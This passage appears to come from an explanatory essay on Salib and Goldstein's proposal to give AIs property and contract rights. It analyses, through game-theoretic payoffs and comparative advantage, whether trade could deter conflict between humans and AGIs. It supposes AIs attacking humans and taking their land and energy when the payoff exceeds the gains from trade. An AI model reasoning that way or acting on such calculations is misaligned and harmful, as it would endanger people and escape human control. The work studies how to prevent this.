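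It is also fragile, because no such right could work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would then have less than 3,000 left after giving the AIs enough to keep them from fighting. The AIs might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that required giving up so much.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Humans could then trade computing power for medical discoveries, for example, in many small deals that courts could enforce. Both sides would gain from each trade, and an attack would end future trade. With the payoffs above, attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000, so peace is better for each side if it expects to gain more than 2,000 from future trade.

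They argue that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. But if trade only increases the value of mutual peace, a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by staying peaceful. Trade would then make peace possible, but each side might still attack out of fear that the other will. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum essay that discusses this model, finds almost no other formal analysis of interactions between humans and AGI.

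In Skaperdas's repeated contests, a longer future makes war more attractive because the winner no longer has to arm. Salib and Goldstein get the opposite result because the winner also loses a trading partner. Their argument therefore depends on humans having something to sell.

They think humans might still gain from trading with AIs, even if AIs became better at every task. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of research or 20 units of maintenance in an hour, while a human can produce one unit of either. To produce one unit of maintenance, the AI gives up five units of research, while the human gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the AI trades the human three units of research for each unit of maintenance.

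This comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade only while the AI respects human property. If human labour were worth 10 a year to the AI, but the land and energy that humans use were worth 50, the AI would gain more by taking those resources, unless the attack would use too many resources or be too risky. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from humans and face no danger in attacking them. They expect moderately powerful systems to be the most common in the short and medium term, so contracts could help keep the peace during that period. Protecting humans afterwards would require an agreement that still held when the AIs had nothing to gain from keeping it.
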